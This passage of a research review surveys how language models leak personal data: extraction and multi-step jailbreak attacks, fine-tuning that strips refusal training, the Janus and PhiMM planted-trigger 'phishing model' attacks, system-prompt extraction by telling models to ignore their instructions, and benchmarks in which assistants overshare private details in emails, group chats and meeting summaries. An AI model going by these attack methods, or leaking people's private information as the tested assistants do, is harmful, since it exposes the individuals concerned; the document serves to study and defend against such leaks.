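The larger models recovered more addresses and refused more often. Li, Hong and colleagues attribute both trends to better memorization, of training text in the first case and of the examples that teach a model to refuse in the second. An operator choosing among the three sizes could not have had both less extraction and more refusals, though extraction rose by only about one percentage point for a tenfold increase in size.

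The multi-step jailbreak also worked on the smallest LLaMA-2 chat model, though less well than on ChatGPT. Li, Guo and colleagues used it to obtain 8 of the 88 frequent Enron addresses, 1 of 50 faculty addresses and no phone numbers, whereas direct questions had produced nothing.

To find out whether models were guessing, Li, Hong and colleagues repeated the extraction test on the Pythia models with invented emails in the same format as Enron's, which no model could have seen. The score on the real emails rose from zero for the smallest model to 6.54% for the one with 12 billion weights, while the score on the invented ones was zero in most cases. A model that could guess addresses from the surrounding text should have got some of the invented ones right too, so guessing cannot account for the Pythia results. The test does not rule out guessing when prompts supply the domain or several examples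 of its pattern, and the team did not report it for LLaMA-2.

The project's website, LLM-PBE, also compares successive versions of GPT-3.5. Later versions carried less privacy risk, but each improvement was smaller than the last.

### When the chatbot can search the web

A chatbot connected to a search engine can copy a person's contact details from the pages that the search returns, without having memorised them. A single page is enough if the search engine finds it, so how often an address occurred in the training data hardly matters.

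Between March and May 2023, Li, Guo and colleagues tested New Bing, which combines Microsoft's search engine with a chat model. Asked directly, without a jailbreak, it gave the correct email address for 47 of the 50 professors (94%) and the correct phone number for 24. ChatGPT alone had recovered two addresses and no phone numbers. New Bing did worse on infrequent Enron addresses, finding 3 of 20, apparently because most of them are in archived files rather than on ordinary web pages.

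New Bing could also find email addresses for people the attacker could not name. When the team asked for examples of addresses at two institutions, it listed 21, of which 14 were correct. Some professors had written "[at]" instead of @ to hide their addresses from software that collects them for spam, and New Bing restored the @ on request.

Contact details that a chatbot retrieves from the web need a different remedy from those its model has memorised. If someone removes a phone number from the only page that shows it, a search-connected chatbot can no longer find it once the search engine updates its records. A memorised copy stays in the model's weights, so the developer has to alter the model or block its answers about that person.

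### Whether public details can leak

Li, Guo and colleagues point out that everything New Bing found was already on the open web. Professors publish their work addresses so that strangers can write to them, and anyone could have found the same pages with an ordinary search. One could therefore object that a chatbot leaks nothing when it copies an address from a staff page, and that refusing would mainly inconvenience honest users. This objection is sound for people who want to be contacted. The 94% figure shows how convenient New Bing was as a directory, but it is not by itself evidence of harm.

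The objection is much weaker for people who rely on their details being tedious to find. A scammer who can request a list of staff addresses, with the disguised ones already decoded, saves hours of work. Li, Guo and colleagues worry more that a system may identify someone by combining scattered facts, even when no single source identifies that person. Their example is a set of New York taxi records that contained no names but could still reveal where celebrities lived and how much they tipped.

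Details can also stop being public. *Mitigating Private Data Leakage in LLMs with Whiteout* (Ha, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) argues that taking personal information off the internet is no longer enough, because a model may already have learned it. People also don't always agree to have their information made public. Enron's employees, for example, did not put their own emails online. The objection therefore works best for current details that people posted themselves for general use, which make up most of the faculty test.

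### Newer models and ordinary people

More recent open models still reproduce contact details when the attacker has the text that precedes them. *Cross-Lingual Transferability of Training Data Extraction Attacks to Recover Memorized PII* (Nazare, Profico and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open models on 4,695 email addresses and 3,000 phone numbers from English web pages, giving each model the 200 tokens before each detail. Llama 3.2 3B, a later model from Meta, completed 329 of the addresses (7%) and 388 of the phone numbers (13%) exactly. ChatGPT's failure with phone numbers in 2023 therefore does not mean that models cannot memorise them, since a name may be too weak a cue.

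The team then translated the passages into French, German, Italian and Spanish. They searched the web for a sample of the translations and found no copies, so the models had probably never seen them. Llama 3.2 3B still produced 183 to 195 email addresses and 55 to 111 phone numbers, depending on the language. GPT-J, which was trained mainly on English text, produced at most 121 addresses, down from 726. A developer who tests safeguards only in English could therefore miss many leaks, particularly in a multilingual model.

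Changing the wording of the passage also reduced leaks. Models leaked only about a quarter to a third as many email addresses when the passage was paraphrased in English, and about a tenth as many when it was paraphrased in another language. In the multilingual models, an English paraphrase reduced email leaks more than a faithful translation did, while in GPT-J and the other models trained mainly on English, translation reduced them more. An attacker who knows only a name lacks the original wording, so these extraction rates overstate what that attacker could get.

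Famous people are easier to look up by name. Ha and colleagues asked Llama 3.2 about 28 public figures, including athletes, judges and technology executives, and told it not to search the internet. It gave a precise birthday every time, a consistent email address in 58% of cases and a consistent home address in 54%. Consistent answers can still be wrong, so the address figures are not rates of verified leaks.

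Commercial developers depend heavily on training their models to withhold personal data they have learned. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025), a review of companies' privacy policies, found that only Microsoft described removing details such as names and phone numbers from users' chats before training on them. Anthropic and OpenAI acknowledge that their training text may contain personal data from the web. Anthropic says it trains its models to "not disclose or repeat personal data" captured this way, even when a user asks for it. The 2023 jailbreak got around training with the same purpose, although current models may resist it better.

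For private individuals, the recent evidence consists mainly of news reports. Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Gave Out My Address and Phone Number* (2026) describes a reporter's tests of several chatbots, in which ChatGPT disclosed the reporter's own contact details. The article also mentions a software developer in Israel who began receiving customer service calls because Google's Gemini was giving out his number.

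Pérez Colomé (2026), in *El extraño caso del hombre cuyo número de teléfono…*, describes a similar case in which a man received at least eight calls or messages between August and October from customers of cosmetic clinics and online pharmacies, after Gemini and ChatGPT had wrongly given them his number. The customers were looking for a business, so the case does not show that typing in the man's name would have produced his number. Outsiders also cannot easily tell whether a chatbot memorised such a number, found it on a web page or made up digits that happened to be his.

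*AI Chatbots Are Giving Out People's Real Phone Numbers*, a May 2026 notice from the University of Washington Security and Privacy Research Lab, describes ongoing research at the university into how people can use chatbots to find information about individuals. To estimate how often chatbots reveal correct contact details, an audit would have to ask about a fair sample of ordinary people, with their consent, and check every answer against their real details.

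## Fine-tuning that brings memorised data back

Fine-tuning a chat model on a thousand examples, or sometimes only ten, can change its weights enough that it stops refusing and goes back to continuing text, including text it memorised during its original training. A jailbreak leaves the weights unchanged, so the model's refusal training may still stop the next attempt.

### Why a little training undoes so much

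Fine-tuning works like the first step of chat training, in which the model imitates written answers. The customer supplies *n* prompts *q*, each with a desired answer *a*, and an algorithm adjusts the weights θ to minimise

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log P_\theta(a_i \mid q_i)$$

The fine-tuning loss falls as the model gives the desired answers a higher probability. It includes no term for preserving the model's earlier behaviour. If every example shows an assistant complying, the model becomes more likely to comply in general.

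A policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI, 2024) reports that researchers undid GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusal training with 10 examples, for less than $0.20. The model then became receptive to requests for bomb-making instructions and malware, although no example had covered either subject. The researchers concluded that fine-tuning had broadly removed the model's guardrails and exposed behaviour that was already there. Between 10 and 100 examples also undid the refusal training when none was openly harmful and they only made the model more responsive to its user. Moderation software flagged none of these examples.

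Chat training likewise hides memorised text without deleting it, so a customer who trains the model to continue text can bring stored passages back.

Fine-tuning can bring memorised data back both in LLaMA-2, using its downloaded weights, and in OpenAI's models, through a paid service that lets customers choose the training examples. Stanford HAI argues that such services bring the risks of closed models closer to those of open ones.

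### Turning a chatbot back into a text completer

Nasr and colleagues fine-tuned chat models to make them behave like base models again. Each of their 1,000 training examples used the first four to six tokens of a passage as the user's message and the whole passage as the assistant's answer. They tried passages from The Pile, a public collection of training text, and memorised text that their divergence attack had already extracted from GPT-3.5.

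They then repeated their 50-token test with 1,000 Wikipedia snippets per model, leaving out anything in the fine-tuning examples. The table gives the share of outputs that contained memorised text.

| Chat model | Before fine-tuning | After training on Pile documents | After training on text extracted from GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.29% | 10.23% | 23.73% |
| GPT-4 | 0.97% | 11.49% | 20.46% |
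| LLaMA-2 70B | 0.0% | 0.4% | 3.71% |

The experiments cost $3 for GPT-3.5 and $30 for GPT-4, which had resisted the divergence attack. The models were not simply repeating the extracted text they were trained on. GPT-3.5 produced no 50-token run from that text, and GPT-4 produced 94 such runs out of 195,382, all meaningless lists of letter pairs.

The fine-tuned GPT-3.5 also produced memorised text about five times as often as the instruct version, which did so 4.76% of the time and had never had the same chat training. Removing the effects of chat training therefore cannot fully explain the higher rate. Training on memorised passages probably also makes a model more likely to produce other memorised passages.

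Later work on books supports this. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reports that fine-tuning three chat models on novels made them reproduce long stretches of other books. Fine-tuning on Virginia Woolf's novels, which are out of copyright and widely available online, brought back text from *The Handmaid's Tale* about as well as fine-tuning on Haruki Murakami's. Machine-written stories, which the models had almost certainly not seen, had hardly any effect. A provider that only checks whether the training examples are harmless or free of copyright would miss this, since Woolf's novels would pass both checks.

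Fine-tuning also lets an attacker choose which text to look for, because a tuned model continues the opening that the attacker supplies. The divergence attack gave no such control. When Nasr and colleagues gave tuned versions of GPT-3.5 the openings of passages from published books, the model continued about 4% of them exactly for at least 50 tokens. For GPT-4, the figure was about 6%. Both figures are minimums, because nobody outside OpenAI knows which of the books were in the training data.

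Tuned versions of GPT-4 also reproduced parts of *New York Times* articles from the newspaper's lawsuit against OpenAI. GPT-3.5 appeared to have a filter that cut off answers when they began to reproduce one of these articles, but the tuned GPT-4 did not. An output filter can still work after fine-tuning has undone the model's built-in safeguards, provided that the company also applies the filter to customers' versions.

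Few of the recovered passages contained contact details. Pattern-matching software found four phone numbers or email addresses in three GPT-3.5 outputs, and one in each of two GPT-4 outputs. The divergence attack had produced such strings in 9.5% of its outputs. The 23.73% is therefore a rate of copied text rather than of personal leaks.

The tuned model was also a private copy and, as *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* points out, no longer the model that OpenAI served to the public. The experiment is good evidence of what the original training had stored, but it does not show what an ordinary ChatGPT user would have received.

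*Retracing the Past* (2025) extracted some memorised text from chat versions of Llama 3 and 3.1, Meta's successors to LLaMA-2. An existing attack designed to counteract chat training recovered exact 50-token passages in about 1% to 1.4% of attempts. Fine-tuning combined with prompts meant to confuse the model raised this rate to between 2.8% and 6.0%. If up to ten tokens could differ, the rate for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 was nearly 19%.

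### Why LLaMA-2 gave up less

Fine-tuning LLaMA-2's chat models brought back only some of the memorised text that the published base models produce. The largest fine-tuned chat model produced memorised text in 3.71% of outputs, compared with 9.64% for its base model. For the models with 13 billion weights, the rate was 1.61% for the chat model and 3.81% for the base model. For those with 7 billion, the rates were 0.6% and 1.33%.

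The choice of examples probably explains only part of the difference between GPT-3.5 and LLaMA-2. The more effective set contained text that GPT-3.5 was known to have memorised, and LLaMA-2 may never have seen much of it. But the gap was wider, at 10.23% against 0.4%, with documents from The Pile, which had not been extracted from GPT-3.5.

The training method may also matter. OpenAI has not disclosed how its service adjusts the weights. For LLaMA-2, Nasr and colleagues used low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a much smaller set of added weights. They chose their own settings and acknowledge that a different method might have recovered more memorised data.

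LLaMA-2 may also have memorised less than GPT-3.5. This is hard to judge, because the LLaMA-2 base model produced memorised text about twice as often as GPT-3.5's instruct version, and OpenAI has never released a GPT-3.5 base model for a fair comparison.

LLaMA-2's memorised data has little protection despite the low figure, because the published base model leaks more than twice as much without fine-tuning.

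### Janus and the recovery of "forgotten" addresses

*The Janus Interface* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2023; revised 2024) describes an attack, Janus, that uses fine-tuning to look for personal data directly. It relies on what the paper calls an association task, in which the model is given one detail about a person, such as a name, and has to supply another, such as an email address. A model's original training data contains many such pairs, but later training on other subjects weakens its ability to complete them, an effect known as catastrophic forgetting.

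The attacker starts with a few correct pairs, perhaps from an earlier leak, and writes each one as a short question and answer. The attacker then fine-tunes the model on these examples for two or three passes and asks about other people using the same wording. The examples help even though they contain nothing about those people. The proposed explanation is that all pairs of the same kind change the weights in similar ways, so training on ten known people also strengthens the model's answers about strangers.

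Chen and colleagues could not look inside GPT-3.5, so they studied the mechanism in GPT-2, an older open model from OpenAI. They trained the smallest version on names and addresses from the Enron emails, then on Wikipedia articles until it had largely forgotten the addresses, and finally on as little as 0.1% of the original name-address pairs. For pairs outside that last set, they recorded the model's internal representations, the numbers each layer passes to the next. They then scored how similar these were to the representations from before the forgetting, on a scale from 0 to 1.

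Most layers, especially the early ones, had kept much of their original representation of each name-address pair. The main loss was in the last layer, closest to the output. The brief final training raised the score in every layer and nearly restored the original representations. The model had therefore kept much of the connection between name and address but lost the ability to express it.

A second comparison supports this account. On a larger GPT-2, fine-tuning on 20 pairs recovered 31.67% of the Enron addresses, while putting examples in the prompt recovered at most 18.11%. The two methods had worked about equally well before the Wikipedia stage, so fine-tuning had an advantage only after the model had forgotten some of the addresses. However, real models do not learn all their contacts first and everything else afterwards, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this staged training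 may have affected their results.

They then tested the commercial services. Besides Enron addresses, they asked where people mentioned in Wikipedia articles lived.

| Model and method | Enron addresses correct | Locations correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, jailbreak with five examples in the prompt | 0% | 0.7% |
| GPT-3.5, fine-tuned on 10 examples | 69.9% | 14.9% |
| GPT-3.5, fine-tuned on 100 examples | 65.8% | 11.9% |
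| LLaMA-2 7B, jailbreak with five examples in the prompt | 0% | 0.8% |
| LLaMA-2 7B, fine-tuned on 100 examples | 0% | 4.8% |

Training LLaMA-2 on Microsoft's Azure cloud, which required at least 100 examples, cost less than $20. Neither service stopped the attack.

The 69.9% leak rate reported for GPT-3.5 overstates what the model had memorised, because a few examples can teach it Enron's address pattern and let it guess addresses. On the largest GPT-2, Janus recovered 35.19% of all the addresses but only 3.71% of those outside Enron's own domain. On a somewhat smaller version, it recovered 15.47% with a single training example. When every example was a Yahoo address, nearly 90% of the addresses the model produced were also from Yahoo. Chen and colleagues did not report a separate figure for non-Enron addresses on GPT-3.5.

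The comparison with jailbreaks also overstates the advantage of fine-tuning. Li, Guo and colleagues had recovered 59% of their frequent Enron addresses from GPT-3.5 with prompts alone. The jailbreaks in the Janus study scored zero because most of the addresses they produced did not use Enron's domain. The figure for non-Enron addresses on GPT-2 is a better measure of the effect. It is small, but about 20 times the 0.19% that the same model gave without fine-tuning.

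LLaMA-2's score of zero on the Enron addresses is harder to interpret. Chen and colleagues suggest that Meta had excluded the Enron emails from its training data. But Li, Hong and colleagues recovered 3.54% of Enron addresses from a LLaMA-2 model of the same size by prompting it with the text that preceded each one. If GPT-3.5 succeeded mainly by copying the pattern, 100 examples should have taught LLaMA-2 to do the same. Either GPT-3.5 was also using memorised data, or the fine-tuning on Azure worked poorly for this task.

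### When the fine-tuning data itself leaks

A company that fine-tunes a model on its own records faces a separate risk that the model will memorise them and repeat them to anyone who can use it. A provider's promise not to train other models on the records does not prevent this, because the leak comes from the company's own model.

Li, Hong and colleagues measured the effect by training the smallest LLaMA-2 base model for four passes on judgments from the European Court of Human Rights. They then gave the model the text leading up to a name, location or date that occurred only once in the collection, and checked whether the model supplied it correctly.

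| Detail | Correct before fine-tuning | Correct after fine-tuning | After fine-tuning, detail near the end of the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | 0.81% | 10.4% | 10.8% |
| Location | 2.6% | 19.2% | 24.4% |
| Date | 0.30% | 6.7% | 9.7% |

The first column roughly shows how often the model could guess the detail or had already learned it, so most of the increase must come from the new training. Locations leaked most, probably because the rest of a judgment often reveals the country. Details near the start of a text leaked least, and the tuned model supplied only 4.3% of the names there. Li, Hong and colleagues suspect that the model gives more weight to the end of a text. A simpler possibility is that the attacker's prompt contains more of the original when the detail comes late.

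An attacker needs the words before a name to recover it this way. A former employee, the other party to a case, or someone with a redacted copy of the document might have them.

An attacker who has a document can test whether the company trained on it, even without recovering any details from the model. The simplest test in the study measures how well the tuned model predicts the text. Given one judgment from the training set and one from outside it, this test would correctly identify the one used in training about 98% of the time. For a model trained on a clinic's files, a correct result could reveal that someone was a patient. Training in the study made four passes over a small collection, which encourages memorisation, so a company that trains more lightly should leak less.

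### Merging with an untrusted model

Companies can also expose their fine-tuning data by combining their model with someone else's. Merging is a cheap way to add a skill, such as mathematics, without further training. If θ<sub>pre</sub> stands for the weights of the original model and θ<sub>*i*</sub> for those of a version tuned for task *i*, a common recipe is

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_{\text{pre}} + \sum_i \lambda_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_{\text{pre}})$$

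Each bracket contains the changes from one round of fine-tuning, and λ<sub>*i*</sub> sets how much of them to keep. The merged model gains the skills and any hidden behaviour of every version in the sum.

*Be Cautious When Merging Unfamiliar LLMs* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack called PhiMM. The attacker fine-tunes a model to respond to a particular instruction by filling in masked personal data from its training text. The attacker then trains it further on mathematics, medicine or programming, so that it looks like an ordinary specialist model, and uploads it to a public repository. If a company merges it with a model trained on private records and puts the result online, the attacker can send the instruction through the company's chat page to try to extract those records. The paper calls the uploaded model a "phishing model", although it doesn't send messages.

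The tests covered four small open models with 2 to 4 billion weights. On Enron data, the hidden instruction recovered 3.3% of the masked details from a tuned Llama 3.2 before merging and 27.4% afterwards. But an ordinary attack, which supplies the text before each detail, recovered 17.4% from the unmerged model. A fairer comparison, between the best attack before merging and the best one after it, shows that merging added 9 to 12 percentage points on Enron, 2 to 4 on the European court cases and at most 2 on a third dataset, and the disguise barely weakened the attack.

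The attacker needs some similar private data to train the planted model, and part of each target record to query the merged model. The victim must also choose the planted model from thousands of others. The attack is therefore less practical than questioning a company's chatbot, and a company can avoid it by merging only models from developers it trusts.

### How providers screen fine-tuning jobs

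Chen and colleagues found fine-tuning services unprotected in 2023, and providers have since described checks they run before and after training. A rejection message quoted in a forum post, *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected*, shows that OpenAI blocks training files with too many examples that violate its policies. The customer who posted it had run every example through OpenAI's public moderation tool, which flagged none, so OpenAI evidently tests training files more strictly or differently.

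After training, OpenAI tests the fine-tuned model in 13 safety categories, according to its *Supervised fine-tuning* guide. If too many answers in one category fail, OpenAI blocks the model from deployment and tells the customer which category failed. Microsoft describes a similar procedure for Azure. A fine-tuning job fails if its training data contains harmful content above a set severity, and Microsoft tests the finished model for harmful responses before the customer can deploy it.

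These checks mainly look for content such as hate, violence and instructions for crimes. Two of OpenAI's categories cover "sensitive" and "highly sensitive" data, which might catch a file of names and home addresses. But no category covers the reproduction of training text, and a file of ordinary web passages like the one Nasr and colleagues used would probably look harmless. Chen and colleagues note that attackers could get around the moderation on OpenAI's early GPT-4 service by mixing harmful examples with many irrelevant ones.

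*Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) warns that testing the finished model can also fail, because a model can behave well in every test and show a dangerous ability only when it receives a trigger known to the attacker. To catch the extraction attacks, a provider would have to prompt each tuned model with the openings of known web pages and measure how much it copied. The provider could also keep filtering the outputs after deployment.

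OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning. Since 2 July 2026, it has accepted new jobs only from organisations that had used a tuned model in the previous 60 days. It will shut down GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and their tuned versions on 14 January 2027. Nobody can screen fine-tuning jobs that people run on their own computers with downloaded weights, so the only dependable way to protect open models against this kind of extraction is to keep them from memorising personal data.

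## Leaks from prompts, conversations and stored memory

A chat model can also reveal personal data that it never memorised, by copying it from its context: the system prompt, the conversation, saved memories and any emails, files or web pages that the service sends along with a question.

The service joins all of this into one sequence of tokens, *c*. The model then writes its answer *y* one token at a time, with probability

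$$P(y \mid c) = \prod_{t} P(y_t \mid c, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Every token in the context can influence every token of the answer. A database can check who is asking before it releases a record, but a language model has no such check. An instruction to keep a phone number confidential is more text in the context, alongside the number. Unless the operator keeps the number out of the context or checks the output, only the model's trained behaviour protects it. An outsider with no access to the chat can also try to extract the number through prompt injection.

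### Recovering the system prompt

Operators often want to keep a system prompt secret because a competitor could use it to copy the product. The prompt can also contain personal data, for example if the operator includes real customer messages to show the model how to reply.

Li, Hong and colleagues tested whether users could get system prompts by asking for them. They took prompts from a public collection of more than 6,000 written for ChatGPT, on subjects such as business, job-hunting and programming, and gave them to six models. Some of their requests told the model to ignore its instructions and print them, while others asked it to translate the preceding text into another language and back, or to encode it. For each system prompt, they counted only the most successful request.

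Each result was scored from 0 to 100, with a higher score when fewer single-character changes were needed to turn the model's output into the real prompt. Output with all the right words in random order scored about 84 on average, so a score above 90 generally means most of the words were in the right order too.

| Model | Prompts recovered with a score above 90 | Above 99 | Above 99.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
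| LLaMA-2 70B chat | 83.0% | 60.3% | 40.7% |
| GPT-4 | 80.7% | 49.7% | 38.0% |
| Vicuna 13B | 74.0% | 64.0% | 50.0% |
| Vicuna 7B | 73.7% | 59.3% | 43.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.0% | 37.7% | 18.7% |
| LLaMA-2 7B chat | 56.7% | 33.7% | 22.7% |

An attacker could therefore usually get nearly all of the wording, though an exact copy was less common. The larger LLaMA-2 model leaked far more prompts than the smaller one. Li, Hong and colleagues suggest that larger models follow instructions better, and a request to print the system prompt is an instruction. Adding a warning to keep the prompt secret barely lowered GPT-4's leak rate, even though the same skill should help a model obey that warning. Size is not the only factor, since the 7-billion-parameter version of Vicuna, another open chat model, leaked many more prompts than the LLaMA-2 model of the same size.

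The prompts in this test were mostly instructions for the assistant. Refusal training may make a model less likely to reveal a list of customers' phone numbers than to reveal its instructions, so the rates do not directly apply to personal data.

### Recovering an earlier conversation

In an ordinary chat, a model that repeats the conversation only shows users what they typed themselves. Repeating it becomes a leak when someone else can query the model with the same conversation in its context. *Reconstruct Your Previous Conversations!* (Chu, Sha and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways this could happen. An attacker might hijack a chat session, or a user might build a custom version of ChatGPT from private conversations and then publish it. In both cases, the service sends the model the stored conversation followed by the stranger's question.

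To measure the risk of a model leaking a conversation, researchers simulated conversations about tasks such as translation, programming and creative writing, then asked the model what the user had said. They scored each answer from 0 to 1 by how close its meaning was to the user's original messages. They also read a sample of 120 answers and found that those scoring below 0.20 were often refusals, while those scoring above 0.80 closely matched the original conversation.

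When asked directly, GPT-3.5 scored 0.79 on average and GPT-4 scored 0.25, with higher scores meaning weaker protection. GPT-3.5 protected creative writing worst (0.91) and translations best (0.67). Longer conversations were harder to recover, particularly from GPT-4, whose score was 65% lower for eight messages than for one.

GPT-4 lost most of its advantage when the request looked like ordinary work, such as putting the earlier conversation into a different format. Its leakage score then rose to about 0.70 across all tasks, while the smallest LLaMA-2 chat model and four other models scored above 0.75. Telling GPT-4 that the conversation was free to use had been much less effective. Honest users often ask a chatbot to rework something from earlier in the chat, and the text doesn't show whether the same person is still typing. Refusing all such requests would make the model much less useful.

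These scores measure similarity of meaning, not how many personal details leaked. Chu and colleagues also tested the models with the Enron emails, which contain more personal data, and found no sign in 50 answers that the models were censoring that data. They ran their tests through OpenAI's API, so the ChatGPT website may have behaved somewhat differently. An attacker who takes over an account could probably read the chats directly, so published custom chatbots are the more important case.

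Wang and colleagues also put several types of personal data into conversations with the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and tried to get the models to repeat them. To test whether the models recognised that something was private, they used conversations about private events, such as a divorce, and words such as "confidentially". Both models could leak information from the conversation history. Across the whole assessment, which also covered subjects such as bias and toxicity, GPT-4 usually did better on standard tests but was more vulnerable to jailbreaks. This may be because it followed misleading instructions more precisely, an explanation consistent with the system-prompt results.

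### When an assistant tells the wrong person

Many leaks happen without an attacker. For example, when a user asks an assistant that can read their files to write an email, the assistant may include information that the recipient should not see.

To decide what counts as a leak here, researchers often use contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004. It holds that information should flow in ways that fit the setting it came from. A patient expects a doctor to have their medical history, but not to pass it to an insurer for marketing. *Can LLMs Keep a Secret?* (Mireshghallah, Kim and colleagues, 2023) explains that the theory describes a flow by whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is, and on what terms it is shared. The recipient matters because people who call something secret usually mean that certain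 others should not know it.

*PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri and colleagues, 2026) gives an invented example in which an aid worker asks an assistant to email a logistics officer a list of households that need extra rations, with their family sizes and registration numbers. The records the assistant looks up also contain medical notes on two malnourished children and a mother. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 included clinical notes in its email.

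The families, the sender and the purpose of the email are all appropriate, but the logistics officer does not need a child's medical measurements to send the right amount of food to the right place. The same notes would have belonged in an email to the doctor treating the children. Software that removes names would not help, because the officer needs them, and software that removes all medical information would also remove it from the email to the doctor.

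Mireshghallah and colleagues built a set of tests called ConfAIde to measure how well models make such judgements. GPT-3.5 did well when it only had to rate how sensitive people would find ten kinds of information, such as health or a social security number. Its ratings had a correlation of 0.92 with people's own (1 is a perfect correlation), compared with 0.71 for the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 chat model.

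The models did far worse on 270 short stories in which one person tells another a secret, and the confidant could later help a third person by revealing it. Each model had to write what the confidant should say, with an instruction to consider privacy. For 261 of the stories, most of the human judges preferred a reply that kept the secret. In ten attempts per story, GPT-3.5 revealed the secret at least once in 93% of the stories, LLaMA-2 in all of them, and GPT-4 in 22%. These figures count any reply that named the person with the secret. A stricter check, in which another model had to work out from the reply whose secret it was, gave similar results.

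When asked directly whether it would be acceptable to share the secret, GPT-3.5 answered incorrectly at least once in only 4% of the stories, compared with 99% for LLaMA-2. GPT-3.5 could therefore identify the rule, but it often failed to apply it when writing a reply.

In the most realistic test, the models summarised 20 invented meetings. In each, three people discuss a secret about an absent colleague, such as a health problem or a surprise party, and also mention something everyone needs to know, such as a deadline. The colleague then joins. The summary goes to everyone, so it should include the deadline and leave out the secret.

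| Model | Revealed the secret | Left out the public information | Made at least one of these mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 57% | 27% | 74% |
| LLaMA-2 70B chat | 35% | 73% | 92% |
| GPT-4 | 39% | 10% | 42% |

LLaMA-2 revealed fewer secrets than GPT-3.5, but its summaries also left out most of the useful information. A model can have a low leak rate just because it leaves out most information, secret or not. The test used only 20 meetings, all written by GPT-4, so the exact percentages matter less than the fact that every model often failed.

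### Oversharing by newer assistants

Newer models still make these mistakes. Tamber and colleagues built scenarios in which an assistant searches a user's tools and saved memories before sending an email or posting a message. In one, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 asked a foundation for a grant and disclosed the applicant's current account balance, although the foundation needed only the event's budget. In another, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had to explain someone's absence in general terms but disclosed details of a safehouse and police protection.

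| Model | Leaked sensitive information | Left out needed information | Did neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 23.3% | 18.3% | 63.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 34.1% | 10.8% | 57.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41.4% | 36.1% | 37.3% |

The test is deliberately difficult. Tamber and colleagues kept only scenarios in which open models had leaked something, so these percentages do not show how often an assistant overshares in everyday use. They also used GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as judges, so both models helped grade their own answers. To make the judgements more reliable, they gave the judges notes from people who had read other replies to the same request. But pairs of human annotators agreed on whether a reply leaked something in only 78% of cases.

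Privacy is harder to protect in a group chat, because everything the assistant writes must be suitable for everyone there. With *N* recipients and *K* private facts, there are *N* × *K* pairs of recipient and fact, and each is a possible leak. In a team of 20, an assistant with access to three private facts about its user has 19 × 3 = 57 possible leaks to avoid, and a single message can reach all 19 teammates.

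*MuPPET* (Ruzzetti, Emde and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 562 invented workplace conversations. The assistant spoke for one employee and had notes that mixed private facts with useful ones. For example, it might know that the employee had a chronic illness and therefore needed a lighter schedule. A good reply would ask for the lighter schedule without mentioning the illness. The study compared replies to the whole group with replies that only one colleague would see.

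| Model | Leaked to one colleague | Leaked to the group |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 14.2% | 26.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9.9% | 23.5% |
| Qwen3 14B | 41.0% | 63.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | 63.6% | 70.4% |
| Qwen3 4B | 53.1% | 59.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.5% | 60.9% |

The leak rate nearly doubled for GPT-5.5 and more than doubled for Gemini, even though the prompts specified who should not receive the sensitive information. Tests with a single recipient therefore underestimate the risk in group chats. The small open models did worst, which is a problem for organisations that run them on their own computers to keep sensitive data private.

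### Whether larger models and reasoning help

Larger models leaked more in some studies and less in others. The larger LLaMA-2 model leaked more system prompts, while GPT-4 kept secrets better than GPT-3.5 in ConfAIde, and GPT-5.5 leaked less than the small models in group chats. One likely reason is that the tests require different skills. A model that follows instructions well is easier to exploit when the attack is an instruction, but it may also be better at working out who will read an email.

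Larger models can also leak in a way that is hard to notice. In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman and West (2026) gave models a secret word, told them not to mention or hint at it, and asked for a short story. The word never appeared in any story, but it often influenced the subject. When the secret was "violin", one model described an old stringed instrument and a bow. A second model then read two stories and had to pick the one written with a particular secret word. It was right for 78% of the stories by Claude Opus 4.6, compared with 50% for random guessing.

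The smallest Llama models Holtzman and West tested, with 3 and 8 billion weights, showed no such effect, but the one with 70 billion allowed a correct choice 84% of the time. Google's Gemma models showed a similar rise. Holtzman and West suggest that larger models make better use of the prompt throughout a long text and vary their writing more, which gives the secret more chances to affect the text. Short jokes revealed nothing, because the models produced much the same jokes whatever the secret was.

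When told to avoid anything associated with the word, most models wrote stories so unrelated to it that the reader tended to choose the wrong word. Someone who knew about this tendency could reverse the choice and usually be right. A story is unlikely to reveal a phone number this way, but it might hint at an illness or a company's money problems, and software that searches the text for the secret itself would miss the hint.

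Tests of conversations between two AI assistants give mixed results on whether larger models leak more. In *Loose Lips* (Sharma, Hussain and colleagues, 2026), one assistant contacted another on behalf of an invented user, for example to negotiate with a landlord. It had an average of 147 facts about the user, only some of which suited the task. Over six turns, Llama 3.1 70B fully disclosed 1.5% of the unsuitable facts and the 8B version 0.9%. In the Qwen3 family, the model with 30 billion parameters disclosed 2.9% and the one with 4 billion disclosed 3.6%. These rates are low, but with so many facts available, even a few per cent can mean several disclosures in one conversation.

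Letting a model reason before it answers has not reliably helped either. When Mireshghallah and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to work through the meeting summaries step by step, the share of summaries that revealed the secret rose from 57% to 61%, and more of them left out the public information. The researchers also read GPT-3.5's reasoning about the stories of shared secrets. In about half of the failures, GPT-3.5 wrote that privacy mattered but revealed the secret anyway. In another 38%, its reasoning wrongly stated that the listener already knew the secret.

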